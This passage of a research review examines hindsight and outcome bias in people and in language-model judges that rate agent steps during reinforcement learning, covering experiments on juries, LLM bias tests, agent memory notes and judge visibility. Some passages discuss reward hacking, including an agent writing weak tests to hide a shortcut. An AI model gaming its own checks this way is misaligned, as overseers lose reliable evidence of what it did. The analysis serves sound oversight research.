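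Their last experiment is the closest to training, because the participants, 111 members of a class on decision making, had to say who should make the next decision. Each imagined that another student was choosing between decks of cards on behalf of them both, and that each would win $20 if the card was red. In one condition, the student drew first from a mystery deck with an unknown mix of colours and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching is a good choice after a black card but a poor one after a red card, which suggests that the mystery deck has plenty of red. The student who lost both draws had therefore decided better than the student who won both.

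Participants drew the opposite conclusion. After the wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them again and 1 became less willing. After the losses, 3 became more willing and 12 less. About half did not change their minds in either case.

Baron and Hershey's first result came from only 20 people, so *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study of 692 people recruited online. Each person saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The difference was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician had made the decision and 0.77 when the patient had. Both effects are much larger than the typical hindsight effect, though they come from a single scenario in which a life was at stake.

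The two groups also differed on whether the result should count. Most of Baron and Hershey's students, when asked, thought that it should not. Aiyer and colleagues' online participants mostly thought that it should, averaging more than 4 out of 5 when asked whether to take it into account. They answered this after rating the decision, so some may have been defending that rating. Only 44 leaned towards no, and they still rated the successful decision 0.64 standard deviations higher.

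The large overall effect therefore comes partly from people who counted the result on purpose and partly from people who meant to ignore it and failed. Clear instructions might stop the first group, but the second is harder for a developer to deal with.

### A flood in Duluth

Juries in American negligence cases have much the same task as a step judge making a foresight rating. After an accident, they must decide whether a precaution was worth taking given what the defendant knew beforehand.

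Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people judge a precaution differently when they know a flood followed. Participants heard a half-hour recording, with slides, about whether the city of Duluth should employ an operator for its new drawbridge in winter. There is no river traffic then, but ice or debris could get stuck under the bridge and cause a flood. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator is worth hiring if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year. Of 25 Stanford students who heard the evidence as a planning hearing, six (24%) voted to hire the operator. Another 51 heard practically the same testimony as a trial, set after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. Of these, 29 (57%) held the city responsible.

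Some of that gap may have come from the setting, since a trial encourages people to assign blame more than a planning meeting does. But the people at the trial also gave higher estimates of the yearly chance of a flood. They had been told to use only the information available when the city made its decision, so they should not have counted the flood in the bridge's first winter, even if it was real evidence that floods are likely.

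In the economic theory of negligence law, the threat of paying damages leads people to spend the right amount on safety, but the theory assumes that courts' mistakes about risk are random. Kamin and Rachlinski point out that if courts consistently overestimate how foreseeable accidents were, people will spend too much on precautions. Similarly, if an agent's judge consistently treats failures as more foreseeable than they were, averaging over more episodes won't correct the error, and the agent may become too cautious even if it never learns to hack its reward.

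### Warnings, reasons and hiding the outcome

Kamin and Rachlinski tried to reduce the effect of hindsight by warning 25 of the 51 people at the trial about it. The judge in the recording told them that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways in which events might have gone differently. Of those who heard the warning, 56.0% held the city responsible, compared with 57.7% of those who did not.

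Warnings have generally failed to reduce the bias, and Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) that they have no discernible effect. Kamin and Rachlinski list other methods that failed, including urging people to try harder and rewarding them for unbiased answers. Some studies reduced the bias by making people write down reasons why other outcomes might have occurred, or facts that supported those outcomes. The Duluth participants only had to imagine other outcomes, which may be why the remedy failed there. No known technique has removed the bias completely. Guilbault and colleagues found that studies that tried to reduce it did not, on the whole, report smaller effects.

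Another encouraging result comes from *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, in which some participants first estimated an outcome's probability with hindsight and then gave a foresight estimate of it. Their average fell from 58.85% to 49.22%, which is about the usual gap between people who know an outcome and people who don't. Answering both questions may help people see the difference between them, or being asked both may just suggest to people that the second number should be lower. A developer would need to know whether the correction is right for each action as well as on average.

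The surest remedy is to hide the outcome. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the harm. They think this may be the only way to eliminate the bias, but doubt that it is practical, because jurors would realise that an accident had happened. Developers can hide the outcome from a step judge by showing it only the prefix. They collect ratings for both successful and failed episodes, so a request for a rating doesn't reveal the outcome.

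### When judging by results is reasonable

Hiding the outcome deprives the judge of useful evidence if the judge could have learned something about the decision from the outcome and in no other way. Baron and Hershey made this point in their 1988 paper, before describing any of their experiments. In *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992), they returned to the question of when judging a decision by its outcome is justified.

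They argued in 1988 that if the judge knows everything the decider knew, the outcome adds nothing to an assessment of the decision, so their experiments gave participants all the relevant facts. But if the decider knew more than the judge, the outcome is a clue to that extra knowledge. An inquiry after a space shuttle accident makes sense for this reason, although governments rarely hold inquiries into policies that turned out well.

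Suppose half of all deciders are careful and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are careless and succeed 60% of the time. A judge who can't tell them apart should start with a 50% chance that a given decider was careful. After a success, this should rise to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%

and after a failure it should fall to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%

A judge who watched the decider take every precaution should not change the assessment in either case. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, criticizes courts for never systematically working out when an outcome is useful evidence of this kind.

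An agent's judge usually has to guess much less, because it can read the same history as the agent. But the agent may know things from its training that the judge doesn't, and a judge that skims a 300-line script doesn't fully know what the agent did. The objection is therefore strongest for long or highly technical actions and weakest for simple ones, such as clicking a link.

Baron and Hershey thought outcomes were especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. With an agent, this holds only if the agent can't influence how the outcome looks. A crash may expose a shortcut the agent has hidden, but if the agent wrote weak tests for its own program, passing them helps to hide the shortcut.

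Seeing outcomes can also make someone a better judge of later cases, and some hindsight bias may be a by-product of this learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people learned facts about some objects and then misremembered their earlier guesses about others of the same kind, while their estimates for new objects improved. A human overseer could get this benefit by rating each action before reading its result, so that no rating depends on its own result. But over time the overseer might come to favour whatever had scored well in earlier episodes, so some of the outcome signal could still enter the ratings, more slowly.

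### From a single verdict to a reward

In all these experiments, people judged decisions in stories, and nobody changed their behaviour to get a better rating. The gap in ratings between a success and a failure overstates how much such ratings would affect what an agent learns, because luck averages out in training and only differences in success rates between choices matter.

In the bypass case, Aiyer and colleagues found a gap of 1.1 points between success and failure. Suppose a step judge has the same gap, and one action succeeds 20 percentage points more often than its rival. Seeing results would then raise that action's average rating, relative to the rival's, by

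0.2 × 1.1 = 0.22 points

on a scale from −3 to 3, which could decide between two steps that look about equally sensible in advance.

Neither Baron and Hershey nor Aiyer and colleagues had a group that rated the bypass decision without an outcome, so their studies can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. When ratings are averaged, this weakness doesn't affect which of two actions training favours, as long as the gap between ratings after success and after failure is the same for both.

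The gap may not be the same, however. If a step judge reacts most strongly to unlikely outcomes, as Fischhoff's students did, a trick that succeeds unexpectedly will gain more from hindsight than a sound step that the judge expected to succeed.

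## Experiments on language models told how a decision turned out

A developer who needs a rating for every step of thousands of episodes will usually get them from a language model, because people are slow and expensive. Models learn from human writing and feedback, so they may have picked up the habit of judging decisions by their results. They may also be better than people at following an instruction to disregard a result. Models are easier to test because an experimenter can give one the same case in two fresh sessions and change only the ending, while a person who has read one ending can't unlearn it.

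### Larger shifts than in people

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 with two experiments on legal responsibility that Kneer and Skoczeń had run on people. In these experiments, someone takes a risk that ends either harmlessly or badly. Almeida and colleagues illustrate the problem with two equally drunk friends who each drive home. One arrives without incident, while the other hits a pedestrian and is often judged more harshly.

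In one experiment, each model estimated the chance of a bad outcome before learning the ending. It then read one of the two endings, with its estimate still in the conversation, and answered six questions. These covered how likely harm had been, how much reason the person had to expect no harm, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment.

People's answers to five of the six questions depended on the ending, and the largest gap was 0.83 standard deviations. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 showed gaps on all six, ranging from 1.43 to 5.97 standard deviations. Gemini Pro showed gaps only on the two questions about likelihood, but it gave usable answers in 28 of 100 attempts.

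Measuring effects in standard deviations exaggerates this contrast. A model gives much the same answer each time it gets the same question, and the average standard deviation was 0.88 for the models and 1.62 for people. The same gap in points therefore looks almost twice as large in a model. If that ratio held for every question, people's largest effect would be about 1.5 on the models' scale, close to the bottom of the models' range. So the models probably did react more strongly than people, but by less than the standardised figures suggest.

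These models' later answers depended on the ending even though each model had already given an estimate. If a developer asks a judge for a foresight rating, shows it the result and asks again, the first answer may not anchor the second. It would be safer to keep the first rating and discard the second.

Whether the shift is an error depends on what GPT-4 was asked to judge. One accident is weak evidence that such accidents are likely, so a slightly higher estimate could be reasonable. But that reasoning does not seem to explain GPT-4's shift. In the other experiment, it read both endings together and put the chance of harm at 50% for each in all 99 usable runs, and its ratings of recklessness and negligence no longer differed significantly. Compared with these answers, its shifts on the same questions when it saw a single ending look like mistakes. It still assigned more blame and punishment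 when the risk ended badly, as people do, but that is harder to call an error, since many people believe on reflection that a driver who injures someone deserves a heavier punishment.

The other models were less consistent. When Claude 2.1 was given both endings, its gaps on recklessness and negligence shrank from more than 5 standard deviations to less than 2, but its gap on blame grew from 4.47 to 6.37. Most of Llama 2's gaps also grew. Showing a judge both endings therefore does not reliably fix the problem. In training, the developer would also have to invent one of the endings.

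These experiments used a narrow set of stories. In a broader study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models from eight developers for 30 biases, including hindsight bias. For each bias they generated 1,000 tests from 200 management scenarios, such as deciding whether to proceed with a drug trial. In each test, the model separately answers two nearly identical versions of a decision, one of which contains something meant to trigger the bias.

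Malberg and colleagues found each of the 30 biases in at least some of the models they tested. Hindsight effects are therefore unlikely to be limited to legal stories, though not every model necessarily shows them. It is also hard to tell from the scores how much weight a model gives to results. Each score is the difference between the two answers' distances from a reference value, divided by the larger distance, so a small change in the answer can produce a high score.

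### Current models told to set the outcome aside

Those models are now several generations old. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tested newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The hindsight test used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. An invented example is a dropped glass that either breaks or bounces. In some sessions the model estimated the chance of an outcome in advance. In others it was told that the outcome had happened and estimated how likely it would have seemed beforehand, sometimes with an instruction to set the outcome aside.

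The version with the instruction is close to Fischhoff's second experiment, in which people who tried to answer as if they didn't know the ending still rated it 9.2 points too likely. Jhang tested for a shift in the same direction, but the models gave the reported outcome a lower probability than they had given it in advance. The statistical lower bounds on the average drop were 1.23 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, 1.84 for Sonnet 5.5, and 0.29 at low effort and 2.42 at high effort for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

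Removing the instruction raised the estimates by 3.93 points in Sonnet 5.5 and by 0.85 points in Flash at high effort. The models may have overcorrected, but Jhang does not settle on a cause. The wording of the question could have contributed, and these situations may have appeared in the models' training data, because the test items are public. When Flash at high effort had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, its shift rose by 4.53 points. A developer who changes a judge's answer format should therefore check the judge again.

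The models were told to judge from the situation alone, so any departure from the advance estimate is an error, including a drop. If a step judge overcorrected for successes in the same way, it would rate an action lower because the action worked. That would still be hindsight leakage, in the opposite direction, and it would push the agent slightly away from actions that succeed. These results do not show that current models would pass the test that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 failed, because it may be easier to estimate dispassionately how likely a glass was to break than to rate a decision that ended in harm.

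Telling a model to ignore something is also different from withholding it. Christian and Mazor drew this distinction in 2026 in work on what they call self-blinding. As Jhang notes, they applied it to discrimination and to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. For step ratings, a developer can withhold the result by showing the judge only the prefix. If the judge then rates the same action in a second session that includes the result, the difference between the two ratings directly measures the leak for that action.

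Withholding the outcome works only if the model has no other source for it. Jhang points to forecasting research in which models had trouble simulating ignorance of events in their training data. This is a serious problem for tests built on historical events but a minor one for step judges, because a judge's training data can't include an episode that an agent has just produced.

### Medical records that run past the decision

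Hospital records pose the same problem outside the laboratory, because later entries in a patient's file show how a decision turned out. Matsuura and colleagues studied this in *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (2026). According to Nakayashiki's *Lessons from Luck* (2026), they found that models' judgments shifted in a way that suggests hindsight when the models saw the complete timeline.

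Such a shift is sometimes correct. A later blood test is good evidence about which disease the patient had all along, so a model asked for the diagnosis should use it. But the test result is irrelevant to whether the doctor acted sensibly on the first night, unless the doctor could have had it then.

*Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) proposes counting the clearest cases, which it calls "hindsight reliance", in which a model with the full record justifies a decision by explicitly citing evidence that was not yet available. The paper treats this count as a lower bound, since a model can use a later result without mentioning it. A step judge that explains its ratings can do the same, so a developer who searches its explanations for references to the result may find only some of the leakage.

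### Lessons written after bad luck

Some agents write notes on what they learned from each run and read them before later runs. If a run failed by chance, the note may warn against a choice that was right. Nakayashiki tested whether such notes change the agent's next decision.

The study used 256 invented worlds. Each has a routine task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that differ only in how often they fail. A log records each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool succeeded in 80% to 93% of them and the worse one in 50% to 70%. In a sample world, the better tool worked 202 times out of 240 and the other 145 times. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so that tool would remain the obvious choice.

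Nakayashiki scripted the previous run, in which an agent picked one of the tools and the run ended in either success or a passing error, such as a temporarily unavailable server. Because Nakayashiki assigned the outcome, it was not evidence of how good the choice was. A model then wrote a lesson from the run, following instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successful and failed runs.

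A fresh session of the same model received the log, the result of the previous run and one note, and named the tool it would call first next time. The note was the lesson from that run, the lesson the model wrote when the same run had the opposite outcome, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki fixed the analysis in advance and collected 90,084 answers from 11 models.

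After the better tool had failed by chance, models that read the resulting lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of next runs. With an irrelevant note they did so in 0.4%, and with the lesson written after a success also in 0.4%. To isolate the lesson's effect, Nakayashiki compared how strongly each group reacted to the failure. When the better tool had succeeded, both the models with the matching lesson and those with the irrelevant note chose the worse tool 0.1% of the time, so the difference is

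(11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

with a 95% interval from 9.7 to 12.6. The lesson had this effect only in combination with the reported failure. When the same lesson followed a report that the better tool had succeeded, models chose the worse tool in just 0.2% of runs.

### How much of it was a mistake

In half of the worlds, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. The effect was 4.2 points in those worlds and 18.1 points in the rest. Choosing the worse tool is plainly an error when the log includes the statement, but it may be sensible otherwise, because a recent failure could be a sign that something is still broken.

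Even then, the lesson added no evidence beyond the log and the report of the last run. But the model that read it was told only that it came from earlier runs, and could reasonably have taken it for a summary of further experience. The session that wrote the lesson may therefore be partly at fault.

Three printed examples suggest another route. In each, the lesson recommends switching to the other tool after an error within a run, which is reasonable advice. But the model that read it applied it to the first choice of the next run, before any error had occurred. Nakayashiki did not measure how often this happened.

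Lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models with the lesson chose it in 0.4% of next runs and models with the irrelevant note in 0.3%. The comparison that gave 11.2 points for unlucky failures gave 0.2 here, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5. ReasoningBank's instructions may explain why unlucky failures had a larger effect. After a failure, they tell the model to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which assumes that something was wrong. After a success, the log contains information that counts against the worse tool. The scripts could also have contributed, because only the agent that picked the better tool gave a reason.

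Lucky successes would be the more worrying case for hindsight leakage, because reward hacking spreads when a bad step gets credit for a good result. The near-zero effect is mildly reassuring, but the models had a long log showing that the worse tool was worse. A judge who sees a program pass its own weak tests has no such record.

The study also measured written lessons and later choices rather than ratings. A model might rate the original choice as sound and still advise trying the other tool next time. Luck averages out in training, but a single note can affect the next run.

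### Large differences between models

The effect averaged 11.2 points but varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool in any of the four conditions used to calculate that average. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna showed small effects of 4.7 and 3.1 points, which did not pass the study's strictest test. The other six models showed clear effects, from 10.5 points in Grok 4.7 to 35.2 in Qwen 3.8 Max. Each model read only the lessons it had written itself, so the study can't show whether the effect came from writing the lessons badly or reading them badly.

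Searching the lessons for bad advice would not have revealed which models were affected. Opus 5.5 mentioned the worse tool in 67% of its lessons after a failure but was never misled, and it wrote in one of them that the failure "does not show the selection was wrong". Grok 4.7 never mentioned the worse tool in its lessons after a failure, but those lessons still led it to choose that tool.

The bare order to use the worse tool was also a poor guide. Kimi K3 ignored it in all 1,024 cases and Grok 4.7 in all but four, but both were susceptible to their own lessons. A model that resists a crude instruction can evidently still be swayed by a plausible account of what went wrong. Similarly, a developer who tests a step judge only with planted remarks such as "this action was excellent" could miss the influence of an ordinary result.

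### When following the score is reasonable

A model can change its choice after seeing different results without being biased. In *REPLAYLENS*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how agents use records of earlier actions and their scores. In their main test, GPT-6 Astra read a history of 24 earlier actions and their scores, then chose among four ways of selecting data to train a classifier. The researchers then either swapped the scores between actions or moved each action, together with its score, to another place in the list.

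Swapping the scores changed the model's choices but reordering the intact pairs did not, which shows that the model connected scores to actions instead of reacting to the order of the list. Following the scores was the right response, because they were the only evidence of which method worked and the model had no way to know that anyone had tampered with them.

When an agent planned a sequence of experiments, false scores in its history still led it to choose worse options and lowered its final result, even though it was collecting fresh measurements along the way. Like Nakayashiki, Xu and colleagues measured choices and did not ask the model to rate past decisions. Together, the two studies separate responses to informative and uninformative outcomes. A step judge will encounter both kinds of outcome, often without being able to tell which is which.

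### Changing the instructions

Nakayashiki tried two ways to make the lessons less dependent on luck. One was a note in ReasoningBank's instructions that told the model to judge whether a decision was sound using only what was known beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision was unsound. The note also warned that a single outcome does not show whether a decision was right. With this decision-quality note, the rate of worse choices after a chance failure fell from 11.6% to 7.5%.

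The other remedy replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with one neutral instruction, which also told the model to say so if nothing needed to change. This brought the rate down to 3.1%. Because the remedy changed two things at once, it isn't clear whether the neutral wording or the permission to change nothing contributed more to the drop.

For the six models with clear effects, Nakayashiki reports these rates of choosing the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance:

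| Model | Original instructions | Neutral instruction | Decision-quality note | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 6.6% | 33.1% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 3.1% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 18.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0.4% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 6.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

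The decision-quality note eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash but made little difference in Qwen 3.8 Max, where the neutral instruction worked far better. Neither reliably helped Mistral Large 4. By the study's criterion, the note reduced harm in three of the six models, and the neutral instruction did so in five.

The note resembles the warning that the Duluth jurors heard, which made almost no difference to their verdicts. Models seem to respond better to this kind of instruction on average, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. The variation between models matters more to a developer, because an instruction that works for one judge may do nothing for another. It therefore needs testing again whenever the judge changes.

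Both remedies also had an easy task, because every failure in the study was temporary and ignoring it was always correct. Nakayashiki did not test what happens when a tool has broken and the agent ought to switch. An instruction that stops a model from learning from bad luck might also stop it from learning from a real fault. That would be a serious problem for an agent's memory, but not for a foresight rating, which is supposed to leave out faults that first show up in the result.

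## Experiments that vary how much of a trajectory the judge sees

In the experiments described so far, people and models judged single decisions in stories or chose what to do next. A step judge has to rate every action in a long episode, including many whose purpose only becomes clear later. Liu and colleagues had models do this with the rest of the episode hidden, partly visible and fully visible, then trained agents on some of the ratings. Their results give a good practical reason to show judges what happened. They also include the clearest sign that a judge can end up rating the outcome instead of the step.

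### Six judges and two questions

Three of the judges were decision models, which answer a question with a choice or a score instead of text and are cheap enough to rate every action an agent takes in training. They were JEV from TypeSafe AI, Decider v1.2 from Perplexity AI and GPT Decisions from OpenAI. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, the ordinary language models that two of these are built on. They counted Qwen as two judges because they queried it in two ways, by having it write a score and by reading the probability it assigned to the answer "Yes". Most of the detailed results are for JEV.

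The agents worked in two text environments. In ALFWorld, the simulated household from the mug example, they do chores such as putting a clean sponge on a cart. In WebShop, they search a product catalogue, choose options such as size and colour, and buy an item that should match a written request.

The judges read the task, the agent's actions and the environment's responses, but not the agent's reasoning or any label stating whether the agent had succeeded. In WebShop, the page that follows a purchase includes a score, so the researchers replaced that page with a sentence saying that shopping had ended. In ALFWorld, they kept the last response because it describes only what the last action did.

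Each judge answered one of two questions about an action. The Value question was how likely the agent is to complete the task in its remaining steps if it takes this action and then carries on as usual. The Progress question was whether the action contributed usefully to the goal. Judges answering the Progress question were also warned not to go by results, since earlier progress still counts if the agent later fails, and a later success does not justify a detour.

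### Why a judge may need the rest of the episode

Liu and colleagues tested the six models as agents before testing them as judges. All six did badly when one part of a task had to come before another. JEV completed 70.8% of tasks that required moving two objects in either order, but only 14.7% of tasks that required cleaning, heating or cooling an object before putting it away. In many failures, the model put the object away immediately.

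The models could identify the missing step, but the easier part of the goal, putting the object down, drew probability away from it. The researchers collected 116 moments at which an agent stood at the destination holding an object that still needed cleaning, heating or cooling. JEV gave 63.8% of its probability to putting the object down and only 14.6% to actions that led towards the missing step. When the researchers shortened the goal from "put a heated mug on the side table" to "heat a mug", the share for those actions rose to 77.6%.

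A judge that sees only the prefix is in much the same position as the agent and may make the same mistake. This is a difficulty for MONA, which relies on the overseer for foresight. An overseer drawn to the easy half of a task would approve of doing it first.

The researchers let the agents continue from these moments and had the judges answer the Progress question about each agent's first action. JEV's average score was 0.41 with the prefix and 0.59 with the full trajectory, and the other five judges' averages also rose. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the judges recognised contributions they had overlooked. But they used only continuations that ended in success, so a judge that simply rates actions higher after a success would have produced the same rise. Failed attempts could have helped to distinguish between these explanations. If an attempt began with a sound step but later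 went wrong, a judge that had understood the task better would still raise its rating of that step, while a judge with outcome bias would lower it.

### How far the rankings move

The researchers also took 167 of these trajectories, apparently all successful, and had each judge answer the Progress question about all 2,849 actions in them while seeing progressively more of the episode. The judge first saw only the prefix, then the action's immediate result as well, and then a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the remaining episode. For each view, the researchers ranked the actions in a trajectory by score and counted how many places each action had moved from its rank when the judge saw only the prefix.

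Showing the judge an action's immediate result moved the action by 1.95 places on average in JEV's rankings, more than half the 3.30 places it moved when the judge saw the full trajectory. The full trajectory changed the rankings a good deal, given that the trajectories averaged 17 actions and shuffling the ranks at random would have moved each action by about 5.7 places.

We can't tell from a change in rank alone whether the judge understood the action better or was swayed by what followed. Leakage can also occur without changing the order of an episode's actions, for example if the judge adds the same bonus to every action in a successful episode.

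### A cold mug in a cabinet

Liu and colleagues print JEV's scores for the heated-mug episode, in which the agent first puts the mug away cold. These are its Progress scores for six of the twelve actions:

| Action | Prefix | Immediate result | Half of the remaining episode | Full trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coffee machine | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Put the cold mug in the cabinet | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
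| Take the mug out again | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Open the microwave | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Heat the mug | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

With only the prefix, JEV gave a high score (0.79) to putting the cold mug away and low scores to going to the microwave and opening it (0.20 for opening), which is the same mistake it makes as an agent. Adding the immediate result made both scores less accurate. The response to the placement confirms that the mug is in the cabinet, which looks like what the task asked for, and the score rose to 0.90. The response to opening the microwave shows only an open microwave, and the score fell to 0.18. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 once JEV could see the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 with the full trajectory.

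This example weakens the case for k = 1 as a compromise. Seeing one response can help a judge that overlooked a typo or misread a link, but here JEV had misunderstood the plan, and the response only made the wrong plan look better. But this is a single episode, and the researchers did not train an agent with a judge that saw only the immediate result.

The score for going to the coffee machine seems to have risen for a different reason. The agent picked up the mug there on its next step, so the response presumably revealed the mug. If the agent had no earlier clue to where the mug was, this case is like that of the identical cabinets, and the rise from 0.49 to 0.72 would be hindsight leakage in a foresight rating. The higher score is reasonable as an answer to the Progress question, because finding the mug did help.

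Showing JEV the full trajectory did not correct every score either. Putting the cold mug away achieved nothing, since the agent had to undo it, but JEV still gave it 0.60. It gave only 0.50 each to taking the mug out and carrying it to the microwave, the two steps that began to repair the mistake. The score for putting the mug away had fallen to 0.47 when JEV could see half of the remaining episode, then rose as the successful ending became visible. Outcome bias would produce this pattern, but a change of 0.13 in one episode could easily be noise.

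### Asking about success or about progress

The effect of the question is easiest to see in a comparison of 462 ALFWorld trajectories. Each contained at least one milestone, meaning an action that achieved part of the goal, and at least one action that changed nothing. JEV read the full trajectory and answered both questions about every action. Its average scores were:

| Question | Milestones | Other actions | Actions that changed nothing |
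|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Progress | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

Within a trajectory, JEV scored milestones 0.36 higher than useless actions when the question was about progress, but only 0.05 higher when it was about success. All six judges separated the two kinds of action more clearly under the Progress question.

Liu and colleagues explain that the gap is small because the Value question has the same answer at every step for a judge that has seen the ending. If the agent eventually finished the task, it did so after its useless actions as well as its useful ones. The judge's answers are correct, but they mostly repeat the outcome at each step, so a trainer learns little from them about which steps helped.

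Hindsight may not account for all of the flatness. An agent with many steps left can waste one without much hurting its chances, so even a judge that sees only the prefix might give useless actions almost the same Value scores as milestones. The researchers compare these scores only for judges that saw the full trajectory, so the comparison does not show how much of the flatness comes from hindsight, or establish that seeing the whole episode makes a judge better at finding milestones. Even with the full trajectory and the Progress question, judges made many mistakes. For each trajectory, the researchers selected Decider v1.2's top-scored actions, taking as many as there were milestones, and this selection missed 36.5% of the milestones.

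A large gap between the ratings of useful and useless actions under the Progress question does not rule out leakage. Suppose a judge rates useful actions 0.66 and useless ones 0.30 in failed episodes, and rates both 0.2 higher in successful ones. The gap is 0.36 in both cases, but the same useless action is rated 0.30 if the episode fails and 0.50 if it succeeds. To detect this, researchers would have to compare ratings of similar actions in successful and failed episodes, a comparison Liu and colleagues do not report.

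It is also unclear which part of the Progress question made the difference, the part about the action's contribution or the warning against judging by results. Nakayashiki's decision-quality note, which gave a similar warning, helped some models but not others. Some developers want the judge to take results into account. *DENSE* (2026), a method for agents that improve by studying earlier attempts, instructs the judge to relabel an action that looked reasonable if later events made it redundant or undid it.

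*trajectory-judge* (2026) separately varied what the judge saw (only the agent's final reply, or all of its steps) and what it assessed (the reply, or each step). Some test cases were altered copies of a run that ended in the same reply as the original. A judge that saw and checked every step distinguished all of these copies from their originals, while one that saw only the reply had no information with which to tell them apart.

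The researchers also reran two of their judges after two months. The judge that checked every step made the same decision as before on 392 of 400 trajectories, but the judge that assessed the reply did so on only 289, although its input had not changed. A developer who compares ratings made with and without results should therefore collect both at the same time. Otherwise, a change in the judge could be mistaken for an effect of seeing the results.

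### Training agents on the ratings

Liu and colleagues then used JEV's scores to train a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The underlying method was GRPO, a form of RL in which the agent attempts each task several times, here eight, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the group's average. To the signal from the outcome, the researchers added

0.5 × (the action's score − the average score in the group)

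so that two actions in the same attempt could receive different amounts of credit. They trained agents with all four combinations of view and question. The trained agents completed these shares of the test tasks:

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Outcome + Value, prefix | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Outcome + Progress, prefix | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Outcome + Value, full trajectory | 69.3% | 68.3% |
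| Outcome + Progress, full trajectory | 82.9% | 71.4% |

Showing the judge the full trajectory and asking the Progress question produced the best agent in both environments. Its lead was largest on the ALFWorld tasks with a required order, where it completed 86.8%, compared with 79.9% for the next best agent. It also finished 74.5% of ALFWorld tasks within 20 actions, while the other three agents trained on JEV's scores finished at most 69.5%. The same setup raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 77.6% to 83.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 73.6% in WebShop.

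JEV completed only 42.9% of the ALFWorld tasks when it acted itself, so a judge does not have to be able to do a task to teach it. The ratings cost between $22 and $30 per training run. For a developer who only wants a capable agent, this is a strong argument for letting the judge read the whole episode.

But ratings made without any results were also useful. The two prefix agents achieved more than half of the best agent's improvement over the outcome-only agent in ALFWorld and at least two thirds of it in WebShop. Hiding the results lowered performance by about four percentage points in each environment, judging by the better prefix agent. On ALFWorld tasks without a required order, hiding them sometimes helped. The agent trained on Value scores from the prefix completed 95.2% of one-object placement tasks and 73.6% of two-object ones, compared with 90.5% and 65.3% for the best agent overall.

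The Value question with the full trajectory gave the worst result in ALFWorld, which fits the flat scores. Ratings that mostly repeat the outcome duplicate a signal the agent already receives and add little information about individual steps. When JEV saw only the prefix and could not know the outcome, the choice of question made little difference, which suggests that seeing the ending did flatten the Value scores. In WebShop, however, the Value question with the full trajectory did slightly better than either prefix agent. Replacing the purchase page may have made the outcome harder to guess there, but nobody tested this explanation.

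These differences are less certain than their decimal places make them look. The researchers took the outcome-only results from an earlier paper instead of rerunning that training. They tested each trained agent three times but apparently trained only one per condition, so the repeated tests don't measure how much results vary between training runs. The same combination did come first in both environments, which is some reassurance.

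The main limitation for hindsight leakage is that none of these agents received myopic training. Every condition included the outcome reward, and GRPO credits each action with the result of the whole attempt, so even an agent whose judge saw only the prefix had an incentive to set up later rewards. The experiment therefore compares ways of adding guidance to ordinary RL. It can't show how well an agent would learn from prefix ratings alone, or whether full-trajectory ratings would bring multi-step reward hacking back into a scheme built to prevent it.

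The environments also gave the agent few ways to hack the reward. ALFWorld checks that the heated mug is in the cabinet, and WebShop checks the purchase against the request. When the measure of success is this close to what people want, a judge swayed by success pushes the agent in the right direction.

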